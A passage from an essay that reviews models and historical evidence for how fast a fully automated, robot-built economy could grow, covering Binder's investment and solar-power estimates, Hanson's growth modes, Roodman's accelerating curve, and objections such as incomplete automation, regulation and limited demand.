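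Binder's simplest model of this change starts with no automated industry and invests a fixed share of GDP in it each year. The automated industry reinvests everything it makes. It becomes as large as the rest of the economy, and so doubles total output, after:

time = (1 ÷ g) × ln(1 + gk ÷ f)

Here g is the automated industry's annual growth rate, k is the number of years of output its capital is worth, and f is the share of GDP invested. Binder finds that total output would double in about five years if f were 13%, roughly the share of American GDP that now goes into physical capital, and in about twelve years if f were 0.1%. Setting g = 0.6 and k = 3 gives 4.5 and 12.5 years for the same two shares. Cutting investment by a factor of 130 adds only seven or eight years because compounding soon matters more than the size of the initial investment.

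A more detailed model covers 71 industry groups and keeps consumption from falling below today's level. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Electricity takes the longest to double among the important industries because it is already large and power plants need a lot of capital. With half of output going to investment and a six-month delay before new capital starts work, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. With 30% going to investment and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes almost seven years.

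Converting existing buildings and machines would save a few months at most, because people still need most of them and houses are poorly suited to being factories. Binder expects that the rush to build robots and factories will raise the prices of physical goods at first, and perhaps draw more people into factory work for a while.

The detailed model also leaves out some early difficulties. It assumes that capable robots are ready from the start and that a planner sends each machine to the industry where it will add most to growth. Real investors would make mistakes and need time to learn how to build automated plants. But companies may expand the relevant industries before full automation arrives, which would shorten the first doubling.

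### Production methods designed for robots

Companies chose today's production methods when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap, and full automation would reverse both. Binder estimates that existing or historical methods, rearranged for robots, could support a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of about four to eight months.

The most certain gain comes from removing things that exist only for human workers, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. This raises growth to 0.88 a year in a version of the model with shorter building delays. Better management would add a little more growth. The most productive tenth of factories produce at least 50% more from the same inputs than the average factory, but Binder attributes only about a third of the difference to causes that AI could remove.

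Cheaper, shorter-lived equipment could help more. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow a billionfold over the life of a machine built to last 30 years, so the machine's later output would hardly matter. It would be better to build a cheaper machine and replace it sooner. Robots would also make it worthwhile to use more labour and less machinery. Together, these four changes raise the growth rate to between 1.3 and 1.4 a year, a doubling time of about six months.

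Older American production methods could also help a robot economy grow faster. Over seven decades, companies replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also increased the capital needed per unit of output. As a result, the von Neumann growth rate fell by more than half. A 1947 steel mill could suit a robot economy better than a modern mill if it made the same steel with less equipment, even if it needed many more workers. When Binder's model can use methods from five different years and includes the other improvements, growth reaches 1.7 to 1.8 a year, and the economy doubles in under five months.

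These faster results are less certain than the original calculation. The estimates of how far designers could cut the cost of each kind of equipment came from the AI model Claude, without measurements to support them. Comparing goods made decades apart is also difficult. Binder did not recalculate the effects of scarcer minerals and fuels for the new methods, and consumption would slow this growth too.

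### The limit from solar power

More advanced technology might allow still faster growth, but the economy would need energy to build its energy supply. Energy payback time, the time a power source takes to produce the energy used to build it, limits how fast that supply can expand. Today's large solar installations have a payback time of about a year. Much of their material is there to make them last for decades.

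Binder designed a solar power system to last just one year. Its panels are thin plastic films that weigh about 100 grams per square metre and lie on the ground, held down with steel staples. Iron-air batteries store energy for the night. Even with power lines 1,000 kilometres long, the system would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to make its materials.

The factories that make the panels, cables and batteries also take energy to build. In a slowly growing economy, each factory spreads that energy over decades of production. If the economy doubles every few weeks, most factories are only weeks old and have made little, so building them accounts for much more of the energy in each panel. After including this energy and the time needed to process materials and build factories, Binder finds that the energy supply could double in 9 to 23 days, depending on the design.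 Transport and other waiting between stages raise the range to roughly ten days to a month.

Doubling every few weeks is an upper bound on growth, based on a single sector, for an economy that uses this kind of solar power. Robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains, and any of them could expand more slowly than energy. In Binder's input-output model, making energy completely free raises the maximum growth rate from 1.15 to only about 1.5 a year, because steel, machine tools and other capital goods then limit growth. At that rate, the economy still takes five and a half months to double.

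The solar design also depends on unproven technology. Manufacturers do not yet make its type of solar cell on a large scale, and researchers have tested the battery catalyst for only hundreds of hours, though it would need to last a year. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at about 100 terawatts, five or six times the world's present power use, although seawater could supply more iodine and other cell designs might avoid caesium.

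## Do economic history and growth theory support so large a jump?

Growth in world output has sped up before. The economist Robin Hanson estimates in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008) that output doubled about every 900 years for most of the past seven millennia, and that the Industrial Revolution made growth about 60 times as fast. Going from today's doubling time of roughly two decades to one year would be a smaller jump, a little over twentyfold.

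### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divided history into growth modes, long eras in which the world economy grows at a roughly constant exponential rate. The revised version from 2000 uses 54 estimates of world output since 2 million BC. Most of these are based on population estimates, which the economic historian Brad DeLong converted into output using a simple relation that seems to hold when people live close to subsistence. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with newer ones from genetic research.

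The table shows Hanson's preferred model. Animal brain size is there only for comparison, as the process that came before human economies.

| What grew | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150-fold |
| Farming economy | 909 years | 4856 BC | 250-fold |
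| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 140-fold |

If the next speed-up were as large as one of these three, the new doubling time would be between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In the May 2000 version, Hanson concludes that the world "will likely" see such a change within a century. In a later version, quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he uses the more cautious "could".

The narrow range comes from the choice of formula. Hanson combines an old mode x and a new mode y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where a high value of a makes the switch sudden and a value near zero makes it gradual. The best fit makes the industrial transition so gradual that the economy has still not reached the industrial mode's 6.3-year doubling time. Simply adding the modes fits the data almost as well, but requires an extra mode with a 58-year doubling time between farming and an industrial mode that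 doubles in 15 years. The same extrapolation then gives a next doubling time of about two and a half weeks, five weeks, one year or four years. The predicted doubling time therefore depends on whether the Industrial Revolution was one big step or two smaller ones.

Hanson also tested both models on data up to 1900. The simple sum, which has the wider range, forecast 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, much closer to the actual 37-fold than the preferred model's 22-fold.

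Growth since 2000 also counts against the preferred model. In its formula, when two modes contribute equally, the economy grows at the average of their rates. For farming and industry in 2020 that average is 5.5% a year, but actual growth is around 3%. Measurement explains a little of the gap, because DeLong (1998) multiplied output per person since 1800 by four, "somewhat arbitrarily", to allow for new kinds of goods, which adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth.

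In his later article for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson calculates that speeding up a 15-year doubling time by a factor of 60 to 250 would shorten it to between a week and a month, but the correct result is three weeks to three months. With today's doubling time of 23 years, the result would be five weeks to almost five months.

Hanson's forecasts of when the next growth mode will arrive are weaker still. In the preferred model, the two most recent transitions imply it should have come in 1976 or 1996, and the growth of brains implies 2072. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) put a change to much faster growth about a century and a half away.

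### Poor data and a smoother curve

Human economies offer only two transitions to study, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, and the evidence for the first is thin. The hunting economy's 224,000-year doubling time depends on a few population estimates, such as 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced one widely used set of estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

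Garfinkel's target was a rival to Hanson's modes, the idea that growth has accelerated smoothly as the economy has got larger. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gives the most careful version:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is world output and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential. Using data since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%. Each doubling then takes less time than the last, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. The full model adds depreciation and random shocks, and its median date for infinite output is 2047.

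Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest. He does not expect infinite output, which physics rules out. In his model, the chance that no explosion ever happens is about 10^−69, a level of certainty that such poor data cannot justify. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. That curve has already failed, because population growth has slowed to about 1% a year.

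Output is also behind Roodman's curve. Without the shocks and depreciation, an explosion in 2047 would have required growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, more than twice the actual rate. The curve also gives little support for annual doubling soon. With B at 0.55, an economy that now doubles in 20 years would have to become about 230 times as large before it doubled in a year. The robot estimates reach that speed much earlier, so they hold only if automation breaks the trend.

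Garfinkel tested the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy, which is stricter than Roodman's claim, and found very little support for it. A single rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution fitted the evidence at least as well. In reply, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the data for AD 1 to 1500 are too poor to use, since an error of 50% in the population of AD 1 could remove the apparent acceleration. But he still preferred the smooth curve to Hanson's modes, because it has fewer adjustable numbers and fits growth since 1500 much better.

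The existing data can't settle this dispute, but the answer matters less than it might seem because, as Cold Takes argues, a growth explosion this century is plausible on either reading. Cold Takes also concedes that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern, so Hanson's estimate of two weeks is little more than a guess.

A third reading gives no support for acceleration. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by a steady amount each year rather than a steady percentage. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that this yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Between these increases, percentage growth slowly falls. This is a good reason not to expect rapid growth from productivity alone, but an economy that copies both its machines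 and its workers could double without any rise in productivity.

### Products that outgrow the economy

Single products often grow much faster than the economy. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each gone through periods when their numbers doubled about every two years. Converting existing factories can increase production even faster. The United States built roughly 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and more than 95,000 in 1944, so annual production doubled four times in four years.

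These cases show that factories can expand output quickly when they can take materials, workers and buildings from elsewhere. American car makers, for example, stopped making civilian cars and used their plants and staff for war production. If a product that makes up 0.1% of the economy doubled its output every two years while the rest grew 3% a year, it would be as large as everything else after 22 years. Its makers would run short of inputs or customers long before then. Fast growth in one part of the capital stock is therefore weak evidence of how fast the total can grow.

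Hanson found that fast-growing activities almost always slow down for this reason, but that in rare cases one changes the whole economy. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. World output took around a century to double at that time, but later grew nearly as fast as the number of journals. Farming populations likewise grew quickly for several thousand years before farmers outnumbered hunters. Hanson considers the match between journals and output only weak evidence about what drives industrial growth. Computer hardware is a counterexample, since it doubled every one to two years for decades without economic growth speeding up to match.

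Automation could be one of the exceptions because labour is an input to almost everything. Hanson points out in the IEEE Spectrum article that wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, whereas farming, mining, energy and construction are each only a small part of the economy. Even a very large improvement in one of them would have little effect on total growth.

Christiano roughly estimated that if the automated part of the economy doubled every one to two years, it would add about five percentage points to world growth by the time it made up a tenth of output, and about ten points a year or two later. World growth would therefore be unusually fast for at least a short period before the whole economy began doubling every year or two.

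### Copying machines and improving them

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review economic models of advanced AI and distinguish two ways it could speed up growth. In the first, machines replace labour in production, so capital can in effect reproduce itself, and growth settles at a much higher, steady rate. In the second, AI also does research, and growth speeds up further as technology improves.

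Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the second effect to explain why growth accelerated in the past and why the acceleration ended. For most of history, new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. After about 1880, people in richer countries began having fewer children as output rose, which broke this feedback loop. If AI systems could replace people in production and research, extra output could pay for more AI systems, and the loop would start again.

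The loop can continue even if ideas get harder to find. Suppose capital has to double n times before technology doubles the output of each machine. If owners reinvest a fixed share of output and depreciation is small, capital then follows Roodman's equation with B = 1/n. Roodman's B of 0.55 corresponds to an n of 1.8, which is within Forethought's range of one to five doublings for robots. If Roodman's curve is right, the acceleration Forethought expects once robots are copying themselves is therefore not unusual by historical standards. The curve does not provide similar support for the first jump to annual doubling.

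### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

Hanson also calculated the effect of automation directly, and the result was much less dramatic than two weeks. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, uses a standard growth model with computers added:

growth = (a + αh + γc) ÷ (1 − β − γ)

General technology improves at rate a (1% a year), the human population grows at rate h (1.5%), and computer prices fall at rate c (35%, or a halving every two years). The exponents α, β and γ measure how much output depends on labour, ordinary capital and computers. Hanson sets them at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02, so the model economy grows 4.3% a year and doubles in 16 years.

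Once computers can do people's jobs, labour's exponent moves to computers. With α at zero and γ at 0.27, the economy grows 45% a year and doubles in 18 months. That doubling time is at least 30 times as long as those from Hanson's preferred historical model. The calculation deserves more weight than the historical extrapolation because it gives a cause for the faster growth, and someone who disagrees can change the inputs.

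The 45% depends on computer prices continuing to fall. If they stopped falling, the formula would give 4.3% again, even with every job automated. This is because Hanson's exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by 71%, and copying machines soon stops being worthwhile. Davidson and Hadshar assume that doubling every input doubles output, as does Binder, so in their models copying alone can sustain fast growth. When Hanson raises the exponents by a fifth, to a total of 0.92, the doubling time drops below six months.

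Hanson chose low exponents to keep the estimate cautious, and Shulman's evidence that output keeps up when populations and capital double together suggests those exponents are too low. But when technology in the model improves with experience, the results depend on differences in the exponents that are too small for anyone to measure reliably. Lowering labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and lowering it to 0.24 makes growth accelerate without end.

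### The 30% threshold

Davidson's report, published by Open Philanthropy (the foundation's earlier name), defines explosive growth as an increase of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the total value of the world's output. At exactly 30%, output doubles in 2.6 years. This is much slower than the robot estimates, partly because 30% is a minimum, set at about ten times today's rate. Gross world product also includes services that robots may not make more plentiful, while the robot estimates describe industries that put most or all of their output into expansion.

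An economy could therefore miss the threshold and still grow very fast. In Binder's emergency case, with delays and consumption included, output grows 38% a year and doubles in 2.2 years. If the economy also gives up fossil fuels, output grows 22% a year and doubles in about three and a half years. Growth of 22% a year would not be explosive by Davidson's definition, but it would be about seven times as fast as growth today.

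### Incomplete automation

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add only about 1% to GDP over ten years. His forecast differs from the estimates above mostly because he expects AI to take over only a small share of tasks in that time. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) notes that in every standard model of automation, including one by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, workers' share of income falls towards zero if automation goes far enough. Acemoglu's forecast is evidence that full automation may be more than a decade away, but it has little bearing on how fast a fully automated economy would grow.

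A more basic objection is that some tasks may never be automated. Aghion and Jones draw on William Baumol's work on "cost disease", the tendency of services such as teaching and live music to become relatively expensive as manufacturing improves. They argue that whatever is essential and hard to improve may limit growth, however good people become at everything else.

Suppose 100 workers are spread evenly over 20 tasks, and output requires all 20 in fixed proportions. If machines take over 19, all 100 workers can move to the last task, which previously had five. Output can then rise twentyfold before labour limits it again, which would take a little over four years at one doubling a year. A few remaining human tasks could therefore end an industrial explosion early, though they would not prevent one from starting.

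Growth also depends on which tasks still need people. If people insist on human nurses and musicians, GDP will grow more slowly than the number of machines, but factories can go on building factories. If the last human task is repairing the equipment in chip plants, it will limit the growth of the whole industrial base. The example also assumes, optimistically, that anyone can learn the last task. If only a few people can do it, output will stop rising much sooner.

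### Adoption, regulation and demand

New technology usually takes decades to spread. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson notes that each past change of growth mode took less time than the economy needed to double under the previous mode. If that pattern held, the next change would take less than about two decades. Hanson's model of machine intelligence includes an example in which computers go from doing a quarter of all types of job to three quarters in four years. But that example assumes output per person is already growing 22% a year, so it can't show how the change would begin.

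Slow adoption by most firms would delay an explosion less than it delays ordinary growth. If a few companies or countries automate fully and reinvest their output, their share of the world economy rises even if others don't copy them. But they would start from a small base. Forethought expects that even after engineers perfect a humanoid robot, it will take years to make millions of them.

Regulation could slow growth more, especially by capping the number of power stations or mines. A cap would have a much larger effect than waiting for permits, because companies couldn't avoid it by planning ahead. At Binder's rate of 0.79 a year, the earlier delay formula gives a doubling time of 2.2 years if factories open three years after companies pay for them. Even that overstates the effect of permits, since companies can apply before they buy any materials.

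The usual reply is that countries that hold back will fall behind those that do not. In the podcast episode that Grilo shares, Binder argues that this makes restraint unstable. The argument is strong for rivals that can see each other growing and fear the military consequences. It is weaker if the leading countries agree on limits, and large factories, mines and power stations would be hard to hide from inspectors.

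Limited consumer demand need not stop factories from expanding, but it could slow the economy as a whole. In one version of Hanson's model, people go on paying for services that only humans can provide, and labour keeps an exponent of 0.05. The doubling time rises from 18 to 27 months, which still meets Davidson's definition of explosive growth.

Grilo's complaint that Binder shows an explosion is possible but says little about its likelihood also applies to most of this theory. The models assume full automation, so they can't be used to estimate the chance that it happens or that governments allow it. Historical extrapolations produce dates and odds, but their record is poor. An early version of Hanson's projection gave a median date of around 2025 for the world economy to switch to doubling every one to two years.
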